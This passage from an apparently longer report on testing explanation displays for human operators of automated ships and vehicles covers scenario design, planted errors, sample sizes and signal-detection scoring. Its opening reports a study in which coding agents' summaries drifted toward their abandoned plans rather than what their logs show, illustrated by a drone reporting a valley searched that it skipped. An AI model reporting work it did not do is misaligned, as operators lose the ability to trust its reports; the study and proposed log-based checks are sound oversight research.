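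They also found that the further an agent had departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan instead of the log. Part of this pattern follows from how they measured resemblance. If the log contains every planned step in the right order, a report cannot match the plan better than it matches the log, so a report can score closer to the plan only after a departure. But a departure does not guarantee such a score, and after large departures the typical report was closer to the abandoned plan than to the log.

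The study covers only coding agents, so the 9 per cent figure doesn't carry over to vehicles or robots. It measures how much of a finished job appears in a summary, whereas the operator of the cargo ship has to judge a plan before the ship carries it out. The study also doesn't show whether a ring around a vessel accurately reflects what the system has considered.

The findings are more relevant to a drone or robot that writes a summary after a mission. Suppose a search drone skips a valley because of strong wind. If its reports drift towards the plan, as the coding agents' did, it might still report "area searched, nobody found", and the operator might believe that it had searched the valley. Instead of relying on the summary, the display could use the drone's log to draw the track it flew and the ground its camera covered. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich similarly recommend showing the plan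 and the log alongside the report, and suggest marking any claimed result for which the log contains no check.

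## Building test scenarios with a known right answer

A display can accurately represent the system and still not help the operator decide. To test whether a display helps, researchers need plans they know are right or wrong, and real voyages rarely provide them. If a ship changes course and nothing goes wrong, the old course might have been just as safe.

Researchers build their own scenarios. They define the decision, determine the right answer without relying on the system, vary the difficulty, and plant errors in the system's advice. Then they choose what to compare the display with and balance the order in which people see each version.

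A group at the University of Western Australia has run many experiments with one such task, in which the operator picks an unmanned vehicle for a mission. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) describes two of them. The group changed details of the task between experiments, and some of those changes seem to have affected the results.

### A choice between two vehicles

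Each mission has a map with a search area and two vehicles that could go there by air, land or water. Three scores beside each vehicle show its travel time, how easily others could discover it, and its fuel consumption. Lower is better for all three. A separate panel gives the weight of each score for that mission. The map also has four symbols for conditions such as rain or traffic, each with a number that raises or lowers one of the scores. A condition counts only if its symbol lies on a vehicle's path.

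Software called the Recommender proposes one vehicle as Plan A and lists the other as Plan B. Participants have 24 to 60 seconds, depending on the experiment, to accept the advice by choosing Plan A or refuse it by choosing Plan B. Because there are only two options, anyone who refuses wrong advice automatically gets the right vehicle. This makes decisions easy to score, but the task cannot show whether someone who rejects a bad plan would find a better one.

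In this invented mission, a storm on the first vehicle's path adds 10 minutes to its travel time:

| Score | Weight | Vehicle 1 | Vehicle 2 | Better vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel time | 45% | 20 + 10 = 30 | 26 | Vehicle 2 |
| Discoverability | 45% | 30 | 35 | Vehicle 1 |
| Fuel consumption | 10% | 50 | 40 | Vehicle 2 |

Vehicle 2 is the right choice because it is better on scores that carry 55 per cent of the weight. Without the storm, vehicle 1 would also be faster, making it the right choice because it would be better on scores that carry 90 per cent of the weight.

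The plainer display shows the Recommender's advice and the weight it gave each score. The fuller display adds bar graphs of the scores the Recommender calculated. Symbols above each bar show which conditions it included, along with the numbers it added or subtracted. If the Recommender left the storm out of its calculation, no storm symbol appears above vehicle 1's travel time, although the storm is still on the map.

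The missing symbol is like the missing ring around the fishing boat, but the operator can work out what the symbol's absence means because the Recommender should include only the conditions that lie on at least one of the two paths. The operator has no equally simple rule for which vessels matter at sea.

Both displays show the map and the weights, so people with the plainer one can also find the error by doing the calculation themselves. If only the fuller display contained this evidence, the comparison would be unfair, because the results would mostly reflect the difference in available information.

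### Fixing the right answer at sea

The vehicle task has rules that produce one right answer. In ship encounters the right answer is less clear, and collision-avoidance software is an unreliable way to determine it. Lighthouse (2023), a Swedish maritime research centre, found in simulations that an algorithm took different actions under different settings. An experimenter who treated one algorithm's output as the right answer might therefore mark a navigator wrong only because the algorithm's settings produced a different action.

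For their ship displays, van de Merwe and colleagues instead had a navy-certified navigator with five years' experience build 70 traffic situations in a desktop simulator. The team varied the situations systematically so that participants would meet a realistic range of encounters and could not just learn to recognise a few.

| What the situation adds | Head-on | Crossing | Overtaking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
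| Basic encounter | 10 | 8 | 8 | 26 |
| No risk of collision | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| The supervised ship must keep its course | 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| The other ship has limited ability to manoeuvre | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| Land nearby | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| Total | 22 | 24 | 24 | 70 |

One cell is zero because a ship that meets a single motor vessel head-on always has to give way when there are no special circumstances. Obstacles ruled out some manoeuvres in half of the 70 situations. The 12 situations without a collision risk keep people from learning to assume that every situation calls for action.

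Two other licensed navigators then spent a day and a half checking the set. For each situation, they said whether the ship was at risk of collision, what type of encounter it was, and whether the ship had to give way or keep its course. They also rated how realistic, complex and likely the situation was. The researchers compared these answers with the intended ones, discussed the differences and revised the situations. Both navigators could misread a situation in the same way, but their agreement is still better evidence of the right answer than the designer's opinion alone.

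To keep the answers clear, the team allowed a conflict with only one other ship at a time and left out groundings, bad weather and technical failures. An experiment to test for missed objects would have to include some technical failures.

The navigators' answers establish which ship must give way, so the researchers could use them to mark a plan as wrong if it kept that ship on course. The answers don't establish how far the ship should turn. To judge whether a 12-degree turn was too small, the researchers would need another criterion, such as a minimum passing distance, and would have to agree on it before anyone saw the system's plan.

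### Keeping difficulty separate from error

In the vehicle task, difficulty depends partly on the weights. Participants need to compare only one score when the weights are 80, 10 and 10 per cent, but at least two when they are 45, 45 and 10. More conditions on the vehicles' paths also mean more arithmetic.

If most of the wrong advice came on hard missions, people might accept it because they could not do the arithmetic, whatever the display showed. The researchers therefore gave each block of missions a similar mix of weights, relevant conditions and types of error.

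Comparing two levels of reliability takes more care, because some missions must have right advice for one group and wrong advice for the other. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2024) kept 90 of their 120 missions identical for both groups. Another 20 differed only in whether the Recommender's information and advice were right, and the last 10 were new missions that kept the overall difficulty even. They then repeated their analysis on the 90 identical missions and found the same effects, sometimes stronger, so differences between the missions are unlikely to have produced the results.

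### Planting errors, including harmless ones

The Recommender makes two kinds of error, sometimes in the same mission. It misses a relevant condition, or it includes the condition but gets the size of its effect wrong. The invented mission with the storm could have four versions:

| Version | Travel time calculated for vehicle 1 | Fuller display | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No error | 20 + 10 = 30 | Storm symbol, +10 | Vehicle 2 (right) |
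| Missed condition | 20 | No storm symbol | Vehicle 1 (wrong) |
| Harmful miscalculation | 20 + 4 = 24 | Storm symbol, +4 | Vehicle 1 (wrong) |
| Harmless miscalculation | 20 + 8 = 28 | Storm symbol, +8 | Vehicle 2 (right) |

In the last version the number is wrong, but vehicle 2 is still faster, so the advice is right. The researchers included such harmless errors to discourage people from choosing Plan B as soon as they noticed any mistake. Without these errors, participants could score perfectly by looking for a mismatch between the map and the graphs, without considering whether it mattered. This shortcut works best on the fuller display, so it would also exaggerate that display's benefit.

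The more harmless errors there are, the better they prevent the shortcut. In Tatasciore and colleagues' 2025 experiments, the advice was right in 80 per cent of missions, and a tenth of those missions contained a harmless error. A participant who spotted every error and chose Plan B each time would be right in 92 per cent of missions, compared with 80 per cent for someone who always accepted the advice, so the shortcut was still worth using.

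Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, included harmless errors in 17.5 per cent of missions and harmful errors in another 17.5 per cent. Rejecting the advice whenever it contains an error therefore gives 82.5 per cent right answers, the same as always accepting it. A participant can do better only by working out whether each error changes the answer.

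Participants in both of Gegoff and colleagues' experiments also had to say whether the displayed information was accurate. This helps identify people who choose the right vehicle without noticing that a number is wrong, but the question may make people check more carefully. In the 2024 experiment, accepting correct advice counted as a hit only if the participant also judged the information correctly, so its hit rates are not directly comparable with those from the other experiments.

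The 2024 experiment compared reliability levels of 65 and 90 per cent, but it counted a mission as unreliable if it contained any error, even a harmless one. At the 90 per cent level, 12 of the 120 missions contained errors, and only some of those 12 included wrong advice.

Researchers also have to decide how often the advice should be wrong. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, chose 75 per cent reliability because earlier work suggested that people are more likely to rely on automation that is right more than 70 per cent of the time, and because 200 missions would then include 50 wrong recommendations to analyse.

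What participants are told about the system's reliability may matter as much as the reliability itself. Those in the 75 per cent experiment were told that the Recommender was "only reasonably reliable automation", while those in the 80 per cent experiments were told that it was "a highly reliable system", though not perfect. If the two groups had relied on the advice to different degrees, the wording could have explained it as easily as the five-point difference in reliability. Participants also found out after every mission whether the advice had been right, which a working operator often would not.

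### What to compare the display with

To judge how well operators perform with a new display, researchers need at least three baselines, including the performance of operators alone and of the system alone. If operators choose correctly in 85 per cent of missions with the display, that is an improvement if they would manage 70 per cent alone, but not if the system alone would manage 90.

The first is the operator working without the system. In Tatasciore and colleagues' 2024 experiment, participants chose the right vehicle in 82 to 84 per cent of the practice missions they did by themselves. This is only a rough baseline, because the 20 practice missions always came first, when people were still learning. Gegoff and colleagues had the same problem in 2024 and said they could not compare aided with unaided performance.

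The second baseline is the system's reliability without the operator. Someone who accepts every plan from a system that is right 80 per cent of the time will also be right 80 per cent of the time. If people with the display do worse than that, their interventions cause more errors than they prevent.

The third baseline is an operator who sees the plan but no explanation. Comparing the fuller display with this baseline separates the benefit of the explanation from that of the advice. The plainer display in Tatasciore and colleagues' experiments is close to this baseline, since it adds little to the advice beyond the weights.

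In 2025, Gegoff and colleagues separated the effects of advice and displayed information more completely. Some participants saw no extra information, some saw the calculated scores, and others also saw how the system had calculated them. Everyone completed 60 missions with advice and 60 without. This gave the study an unaided baseline and a condition that earlier studies had lacked, in which people saw the system's calculations but no recommended vehicle. Without that condition, the researchers could not have told whether the calculations were useful in themselves or only for checking advice. In this experiment, showing the calculations improved people's choices only when they also had advice.

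Ship researchers have also used an unaided baseline. In a study by Lighthouse (2022), navigators completed three traffic scenarios, each with three ships, both with and without a decision aid. The researchers could then compare the ships' tracks and interview the navigators about the aid. But three scenarios leave little room for planted errors, because if one plan in five were wrong, most participants would see at most one.

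### Order, practice and a preview of the mission

When the same person uses two displays, they will usually do better with the second because they have had more practice. Changing the order for half the participants balances this out. The missions need the same treatment, in case one set is easier than the other. With two displays and two sets, that takes four groups:

| Group | First block | Second block |
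|---|---|---|
| 1 | Plainer display, set A | Fuller display, set B |
| 2 | Plainer display, set B | Fuller display, set A |
| 3 | Fuller display, set A | Plainer display, set B |
| 4 | Fuller display, set B | Plainer display, set A |

Balancing the order of the displays removes the advantage of going second only if practice helps equally whichever display comes first. Someone who starts with the fuller display may learn how the Recommender goes wrong and then check the map more carefully when the graphs disappear. The plainer display would then look better than it is. Comparing only the first blocks avoids this problem, but it uses half the data and tests people when they are least practiced.

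The 2025 experiments by Tatasciore and colleagues show how much these choices can matter. In the first experiment, the plainer and fuller displays appeared in random order within one block. Each mission began with a six-second preview of the weights and conditions, without the vehicles' scores or any advice. Participants were no better at telling right advice from wrong with the fuller display, although the group had found that benefit several times before.

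For the second experiment, the researchers gave each display its own block and removed the preview. The result moved closer to the earlier ones. Either change could explain this, since people may need an unbroken run with a display to learn how to use it, and the preview may already have shown them some of what the fuller display would highlight. The experiments do not show which change mattered, because the researchers made both together and also dropped a difficulty rating and a warning about high-risk missions.

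Separate blocks are closer to real use, since an operator's display would not normally change from one plan to the next. A preview can also reflect real use, because an operator ashore may have watched the traffic for several minutes before the ship proposes a turn and may already know which vessels matter. A test without a preview is better at detecting a benefit from the display, but could overestimate that benefit on a long watch.

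Practice also mattered. In the first of the second experiment's three blocks, people using the fuller display were no better at judging the advice than people using the plainer one. In the third block, people using the fuller display were clearly better. These comparisons are less certain than the main results because they involve different people, with only about 30 for each display. Still, researchers who stopped after the first block might have concluded that the fuller display was useless.

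### How many people, and how many errors

Tatasciore and colleagues calculated that they needed at least 73 people. Their earlier experiments had found an average effect of *d* = 0.43, where *d* is the average difference between two displays divided by how much that difference varies from person to person. They wanted a 95 per cent chance of detecting an effect of that size. With the usual 5 per cent significance level, the number of people is roughly

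people = ((1.96 + 1.645) / *d*)²

which gives 70, and a small correction brings it to 73. An effect of 0.2 would take about 325 people. A null result from 73 people is therefore fairly good evidence against a moderate effect, but says little about a small one.

The calculation also does not guarantee a precise measure of how often people refuse wrong advice, because the advice was wrong in only ten of the 50 missions each person had with each display. Someone who refuses wrong advice 70 per cent of the time in the long run could easily refuse it in five to nine of those ten missions.

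To estimate a 70 per cent correct-rejection rate to within 10 percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence, researchers need

wrong-advice trials = 1.96² × 0.7 × 0.3 / 0.1² ≈ 81

if the trials are independent. The more reliable the system, the more right advice people have to work through before they have seen 81 errors. The last column allows 30 seconds for each trial.

| Reliability | Trials needed for 81 errors | Time |
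|---|---|---|
| 75% | 324 | 2.7 hours |
| 80% | 405 | 3.4 hours |
| 90% | 810 | 6.8 hours |
| 95% | 1,620 | 13.5 hours |
| 99% | 8,100 | 67.5 hours |

This explains why experimenters use systems that are wrong far more often than anyone would accept at sea. In military searches of the seabed, operators often inspect whole sets of sonar data without finding a threat, according to *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*. This example concerns rare threats rather than rare system errors, but a test that reproduced either at its real rate would consist almost entirely of waiting.

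Trials from the same person are not independent, which further raises the number needed. In the 2024 experiment with 75 per cent reliability, each person received 25 wrong recommendations with each display. If everyone had been equally good at rejecting them, correct-rejection rates would have varied by chance with a standard deviation of about 9 points. The actual standard deviation was about 20 points, so some people were much better than others. With that much variation, estimating the rate to within 10 points takes about 16 people and 400 trials with wrong recommendations, roughly five times as many trials as the simple formula gives.

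Researchers can avoid this by planting one error for each person. If 81 people each judge 100 plans, one of which is wrong, the errors are independent and the system is 99 per cent reliable. Each session would last about 50 minutes. The error would also surprise people more than an error in a test where one plan in five is wrong, so the result should be a better guide to real supervision.

Comparing two displays can require many participants. Suppose people refuse the wrong plan 70 per cent of the time with one display and 80 per cent with the other. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 290 people for each display, who would judge 58,000 plans between them. The Western Australian experiments described here had between 73 and 193 participants.

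## Scoring operators' decisions against the right answer

If researchers know whether each plan was right, they can separately count the correct plans that operators rejected and the incorrect plans they accepted. The overall share of correct decisions does not distinguish between these two errors.

The 2024 experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues reports most of the scores that researchers use. In the experiment, 131 students did the vehicle task, with 100 missions on the plainer display and 100 on the fuller one. The advice was right 75 per cent of the time. For 67 students, the software also gave a confidence level with its advice. The first results below come from the other 64.

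### Counting both kinds of error

The hit rate is the share of right plans that people accepted, and the false-alarm rate is the share of wrong plans that they accepted. The correct-rejection rate is 1 minus the false-alarm rate.

With the fuller display, the hit rate rose from .85 to .91, while the correct-rejection rate hardly changed, at .72 and .73. (One summary table in the paper seems to have the hit rates for the two displays swapped, but the text and a more detailed table agree with these figures.) In 100 missions with 75 right plans and 25 wrong ones, those rates give roughly these numbers:

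| Per 100 missions | Plainer display | Fuller display |
|---|---|---|
| Right plans accepted | 64 | 68 |
| Right plans rejected | 11 | 7 |
| Wrong plans rejected | 18 | 18 |
| Wrong plans accepted | 7 | 7 |

The unrounded figures give about 82 per cent correct decisions with the plainer display and 87 per cent with the fuller one. Nearly all of the improvement came from operators accepting more correct plans.

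Both figures are above the 75 per cent someone would score by accepting every plan. But the students chose the right vehicle 84 per cent of the time when practising unaided, so they did slightly worse with the plainer display and slightly better with the fuller one. Because practice came first, the fuller display's small advantage is uncertain.

A single score can hide the same pattern in other tasks. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations increased how often people relied on AI advice appropriately, by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice in 37.7 per cent of cases with explanations and 40.0 per cent without, a difference that could be due to chance.

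### Separating discrimination from willingness to agree

A hit rate can rise because operators have become better at recognising right plans or because they have become readier to accept any plan. Signal detection theory separates these causes by assuming that every plan gives the operator some amount of evidence that it is right, and that the operator accepts the plan when this evidence passes a threshold. Right plans give more evidence on average than wrong ones, but some wrong plans give more than some right ones.

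Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the average evidence for right plans and for wrong ones, measured in standard deviations. Agreement bias, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. A negative c means that the operator accepts plans on less evidence. The formulas are

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

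where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. A proportion of .50 becomes 0, .84 becomes about 1, and .16 becomes about −1. For the 64 students, the average rates give:

| | Plainer display | Fuller display |
|---|---|---|
| z(hit rate) | z(.85) = 1.04 | z(.91) = 1.34 |
| z(false-alarm rate) | z(.28) = −0.58 | z(.27) = −0.61 |
| d′ from these rates | 1.62 | 1.95 |
| c from these rates | −0.23 | −0.36 |
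| Average d′ in the paper | 1.79 | 2.18 |
| Average c in the paper | −0.23 | −0.40 |

d′ rose even though people caught no more wrong plans, because they accepted more of the right ones. Their hit rate rose from .85 to .91, while they still accepted 28 per cent of the wrong plans. If the fuller display had only made them readier to agree, d′ would have stayed the same and they would have accepted 39 per cent of the wrong plans. The display must therefore have helped them tell right plans from wrong ones. Had they kept their hit rate at .85, the higher d′ would have let them reject about 82 per cent of the wrong plans instead of 72 per cent.

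The d′ values in the paper are higher because the researchers calculated d′ for each person before averaging. The order matters because z changes faster as a proportion gets closer to 0 or 1. Suppose one student has a hit rate of .75 and a false-alarm rate of .45, and another has rates of .95 and .11. Their d′ values are 0.80 and 2.87, which average 1.84. Their average rates are .85 and .28, the same as for the plainer display, and give a d′ of 1.62. Averaging individual values is better for comparing displays in the same people, but readers can't reproduce the result from average rates alone.

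Rates of 0 and 1 need an adjustment because their z-scores are infinite. Tatasciore and colleagues replaced a rate of 0 with 0.5/*n* and a rate of 1 with (*n* − 0.5)/*n*, where *n* is the number of plans used to calculate the rate. Someone who rejected all 25 wrong plans therefore received a false-alarm rate of .02 instead of 0.

The formulas also assume that the evidence varies equally for right and wrong plans. *Correcting for unequal variance in signal detection models using response time* compared d′ with measures that don't make this assumption in 11 visual detection datasets. On average, d′ was 36 per cent higher than the corrected measure based on response times, and the gap was larger for people with stricter thresholds. If two displays lead to different thresholds, the formula could therefore account for part of a difference in d′. The main finding about the vehicles doesn't depend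 on this assumption, because hits rose and correct rejections did not fall.

A high d′ also does not show that people examined the advice. Suppose a student ignored it and picked the right vehicle in 84 per cent of missions, both when the advice was right and when it was wrong. The student's hit and correct-rejection rates would both be .84, giving a d′ of 1.99 and a c of 0. The student would therefore appear to judge the advice about as well as the average student with the fuller display.

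Studies also differ in what they count as a signal. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, had 290 people judge whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme, some with help from an AI system that was right 70 per cent of the time. A hit meant saying "present" when the theme was present. People who received recommendations needed less evidence to say "present" than people without AI help, although neither d′ nor overall accuracy differed significantly. Because c in this study measures a tendency to say "present", it can't be compared directly with a c that measures a tendency to accept a plan.

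### What stated confidence changed

The students who saw the software's confidence are a clear example of c changing without a change in d′. They learned in training that "highly confident" advice was right 90 per cent of the time and "somewhat confident" advice 60 per cent of the time, and these rates were accurate. The table averages their results over both displays, and its last row combines the rates above it.

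| | Somewhat confident | Highly confident |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 87% | 91% |
| Correct rejections | 74% | 64% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.87 | 1.80 |
| Agreement bias (c) | −0.23 | −0.53 |
| Time for a correct decision | 12.0 s | 10.3 s |
| Workload, from 1 to 10 | 4.47 | 4.18 |
| Correct decisions | 82% | 88% |

When the software was highly confident, students agreed with it more often, whether it was right or wrong. The change in c was large and statistically significant, but the change in d′ was not. Over all missions, students who saw the confidence statements did no better than those who did not, because the extra agreement on some missions roughly balanced the extra doubt on others. The fuller display did not change this.

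The last row shows that the students contributed most in the "somewhat confident" missions. They were right in 82 per cent of these, and would have been right in 60 per cent by accepting all the advice. In the "highly confident" missions they were right 88 per cent of the time, slightly less often than the advice. If operators checked only the doubtful plans, nobody would catch the errors in the plans rated "highly confident".

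The d′ for highly confident advice is also imprecise, because each student received only five highly confident wrong plans with each display. The adjustment for perfect scores makes this worse, since a student who judged every plan correctly would get a d′ of about 3.6 for the highly confident advice and 4.1 for the rest. A small benefit from high confidence could have gone undetected.

### When one error costs more than the other

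In the vehicle task, both errors had the same result, which was the wrong vehicle. On the cargo ship, rejecting a sound turn might cost a few minutes, while accepting a bad one might cause a collision. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* describes how to attach a cost or benefit to each of the four outcomes. A designer can then compare displays by

total cost = right plans rejected × cost of each + wrong plans accepted × cost of each

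Suppose that rejecting a right plan carries a penalty of 1 point. If accepting a wrong one also carries 1 point, errors in 100 vehicle missions total 18.25 points with the plainer display and 13.5 with the fuller one, a reduction of 26 per cent. If accepting a wrong plan carries 20 points, the totals are 151.25 and 141.75, a reduction of only 6 per cent, because the fuller display does little to reduce the number of wrong plans that operators accept.

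In other experiments, weighting errors by the harm they do can reverse the result. In Chan's vessel identification study, people who saw reasons as well as colours rejected about seven fewer right recommendations per 100 vessels and accepted about two more wrong ones. The display with reasons is better only if accepting a wrong recommendation does less than about 3.4 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. The increase in wrong acceptances may have been chance, so the 3.4 figure illustrates the method but is not a basis for choosing between the displays.

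Costs also determine how willing an operator should be to agree. *Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory* derives separate thresholds for making the most correct decisions and for earning the most reward. Under the equal-variance model, the best threshold is

best c = ln[(share of wrong plans × cost of accepting one) / (share of right plans × cost of rejecting one)] / d′

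where ln is the natural logarithm. For an operator with a d′ of 2, this gives:

| Plans that are right | Cost of accepting a wrong plan, compared with rejecting a right one | Best c | Hits | Correct rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | The same | −0.55 | 94% | 67% |
| 75% | 3 times | 0 | 84% | 84% |
| 75% | 10 times | 0.60 | 65% | 95% |
| 95% | The same | −1.47 | 99% | 32% |
| 95% | 10 times | −0.32 | 91% | 75% |

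A negative c is therefore not a fault in itself. If both kinds of error were equally bad, the best value for the students using the fuller display would have been about −0.50, so their value of −0.40 was slightly too cautious. With a system that is right 95 per cent of the time, an operator who wants to make as many correct decisions as possible should accept about two-thirds of the wrong plans. Researchers who reward participants only for correct decisions encourage this policy, which would be alarming on a ship.

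Researchers should agree before the test on how serious each kind of mistake is and explain this to participants. Otherwise, they cannot tell whether a participant who accepted a bad plan missed the flaw or saw it and thought it would not matter much.

### Awareness, time, workload and trust

Decision scores show how often people accepted a wrong plan, but not why. An operator who accepts the turn towards the fishing boat may not have noticed the boat, or may have noticed it and assumed the ship would pass clear. Awareness questions can help tell these cases apart. The experimenter could stop the simulation just before the decision and ask which vessels the system has not marked and how close each will come to the ship.

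*Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026) examined 14 earlier reviews covering at least 477 studies. The best-supported method freezes the simulation before asking questions. It detected 85.5 per cent of the differences in awareness that researchers had expected across 152 studies, and 94 per cent in the 64 studies that used it as intended. A common alternative, which asks questions while the task continues and records how long people take to answer, detected only 64 per cent. Its scores may partly reflect workload, because people can look up the answers on the screen or wait for a quieter moment to respond.

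The reviews disagree about whether stopping the task affects how people perform. In tests of explanation displays, asking about unmarked vessels also risks prompting people to look for them. Researchers can reduce this risk by asking about many things at unpredictable times, or by using separate scenarios for the awareness questions and the planted errors.

Asking people to rate their own awareness is easier, but most studies found no significant correlation between these ratings and people's answers to questions that test awareness. Moens and colleagues report that the ratings may reflect confidence and workload instead, and that people who have just succeeded may rate their awareness too highly. They also warn against inferring awareness from performance. For example, a navigator can accept a safe turn without noticing half the traffic.

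Decision time shows whether a display is usable in the time available. In the 2024 experiment, students without confidence statements took an average of 11.9 seconds to make a correct decision with the plainer display and 10.7 with the fuller one. But almost four in five of those correct decisions were acceptances, so the averages mostly reflect how quickly students accepted correct plans. Separate times for acceptances and rejections would be more useful, especially because correct rejections took longer with the fuller displays in Chan's study.

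Workload ratings can help identify when operators are near their limit. Students rated their workload after every mission, and the average for those who weren't shown confidence statements fell from 4.56 to 4.31 out of 10 with the fuller display. A low rating may mean that the display made checking easier, or that people checked less. The confidence results illustrate the second possibility, since students decided faster and reported less workload when the software's confidence was high, but caught fewer of its errors.

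Trust ratings help predict whether people will want to use a system. In the same group, average trust rose from 2.29 to 2.58 out of 5 with the fuller display. The advice was equally reliable with both displays, so the increase can't reflect better advice. Trusting advice more may be reasonable when it is easier to check, but the students were no better at refusing wrong plans with the fuller display.

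Trust ratings predict behaviour only loosely. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) measured how much people said they relied on an AI system and how often they followed its advice. The correlation was .425, so the ratings accounted for about 18 per cent of the variation in behaviour. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, people followed the automation more as its reliability rose and less as it fell, but their trust ratings did not change.

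### Recording the operator's own answer first

An operator who accepts a correct plan might have chosen the same action without it. Researchers can test whether the plan changed the decision by asking for the operator's own answer, then showing the plan and asking for a final answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of AI advice and found that 20 used a procedure of this kind.

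If the first answer and the advice agree, the final answer shows little about reliance, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out. The useful cases are the disagreements. With two options, there are four possibilities:

| First answer | Advice | Final answer | What the operator did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Switched correctly |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Failed to switch |
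| Right | Wrong | Right | Resisted correctly |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Switched wrongly |

Two measures follow from the table:

relative AI reliance = correct switches / (correct switches + failures to switch)

relative self-reliance = correct resistance / (correct resistance + wrong switches)

A study needs to measure both how often people switch to right advice and how often they resist wrong advice, because a display can improve one while harming the other. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations containing examples made people more likely to switch to right advice than explanations based on features of the case did. But people who saw examples were less likely to resist wrong advice than people who saw no explanation. Some studies count only how often people switch, which would combine the benefit and the harm in one number.

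*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, including medical diagnosis and the detection of faked videos. People who disagreed with correct advice adopted it only 34 per cent of the time, while those who disagreed with wrong advice kept their own correct answer 80 per cent of the time. Treating these as a hit rate of .34 and a false-alarm rate of .20 gives a d′ of about 0.43, meaning people were not very good at telling when to change their minds, and a c of about 0.63, meaning they were reluctant to do so.

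That positive c is compatible with the negative values from the vehicle task because Berger and colleagues counted only cases in which people had already disagreed with the advice. The vehicle scores include every mission, even those in which the student would have chosen the recommended vehicle anyway.

The switching rates also show how little advice can add. Suppose an operator is right in 84 of 100 missions alone, the system is right in 75, and their errors are independent:

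| Operator's first answer | System's advice | Missions | Right final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 63 | 63 |
| Right | Wrong | 21 | 17 (80% resist) |
| Wrong | Right | 12 | 4 (34% switch) |
| Wrong | Wrong | 4 | 0 |

The operator ends with 84 right answers, the same number as without the advice, because the system corrects four errors and causes four others.

A first answer also lets researchers estimate the best result anyone could have achieved. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) proposes comparing people with an ideal decision-maker who combines the information in those people's own predictions with the information in the advice. If this ideal decision-maker would be right only 86 per cent of the time, a better display would not help much for an operator who is already right 84 per cent of the time.

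However, answering first changes the task. People may defend the answer they have given, and they have already studied the scene when the plan appears. *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* suggests that answering first may also change how people see the advice in relation to their own performance, which might explain why trust did not follow reliability in that study. On the cargo ship, the plan and the traffic would usually be on the screen together, and the operator might not have time to work out their own turn. Researchers could ask for a first answer in only some scenarios and check whether people accept wrong plans equally often in the rest.

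## Why operators still accept wrong plans, and what has been tried

Students who used the fuller display in the vehicle task accepted more right plans but caught no more of the wrong ones. To see whether this held across experiments, Tatasciore and colleagues combined their two 2025 experiments with four earlier ones by the same group. All six compared a plainer display with a fuller one. The analysis gave more weight to experiments that measured the difference more precisely, and allowed the true effect to vary between experiments.

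| Measure | Average effect of the fuller display |
|---|---|
| Right plans accepted (hits) | More |
| Wrong plans refused (correct rejections) | No reliable change |
| Sensitivity (d′) | Higher |
| Tendency to agree | Stronger |
| Time for a correct decision | Shorter |
| Workload | Lower |
| Trust and usability | Higher |

The last three rows each use data from five of the six experiments. One experiment controlled how long people had to decide, so its decision times were not comparable. Another mixed the two displays in a single block, so people could not rate them separately. The group included its own null results, which makes the averages more believable, but all six experiments used versions of one simplified task.

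People can become better at judging plans and still accept as many wrong ones. Rearranging the formulas for d′ and c shows how:

z(hit rate) = d′/2 − c

z(correct-rejection rate) = d′/2 + c

A higher d′, meaning a better ability to tell right plans from wrong ones, raises both the rate of accepting right plans (hits) and the rate of refusing wrong ones (correct rejections). A more negative c, meaning a greater readiness to agree, raises the hit rate but lowers the correct-rejection rate. In the 2024 experiment with 64 students, half the rise in d′ was about 0.20 and c fell by 0.17, so the two effects added up for right plans and almost cancelled for wrong ones. In the first of the 2025 experiments, c fell from −0.30 to −0.48 without a significant change in d′. People refused the fewest wrong plans with the fuller display, though that difference could be chance.

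To help people refuse wrong plans, a remedy must either improve their judgement without making them more willing to agree, or make them less willing to agree without harming their judgement. The formulas don't explain why fuller displays make people more willing to agree.

### What other reviews found

Van de Merwe and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*. In six of the 17 experiments they reviewed, people responded to proposals from an automated system. According to the review, people in three of these were better at using right proposals and rejecting wrong ones with greater transparency. In one of the three, software called the Recommender offered two plans for using unmanned vehicles, much as in the Western Australian task. Some experiments found no difference in decision accuracy, but none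 found a decline.

Gegoff and colleagues, by contrast, cite experiments in which people rejected fewer wrong plans when displays showed more information. Both statements can be true, because overall accuracy can rise while correct rejections fall. The review also covered only work published by early January 2021, before most of the vehicle-task experiments.

Two meta-analyses also disagree. According to Pharmer and colleagues, *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency* (Sargent, Walters and Wickens, 2023) found that transparency had a large benefit to accuracy and a medium benefit to speed, and that it made people depend more on the automation. *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* (Rajabiyazdi) combined ten studies and could not conclude that transparency improves performance on average.

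The summaries probably differ in which studies and measures they include. A large gain in accuracy is also consistent with the vehicle results, because people who rely more on mostly correct advice become more accurate even if they catch no more errors.

### Three possible explanations

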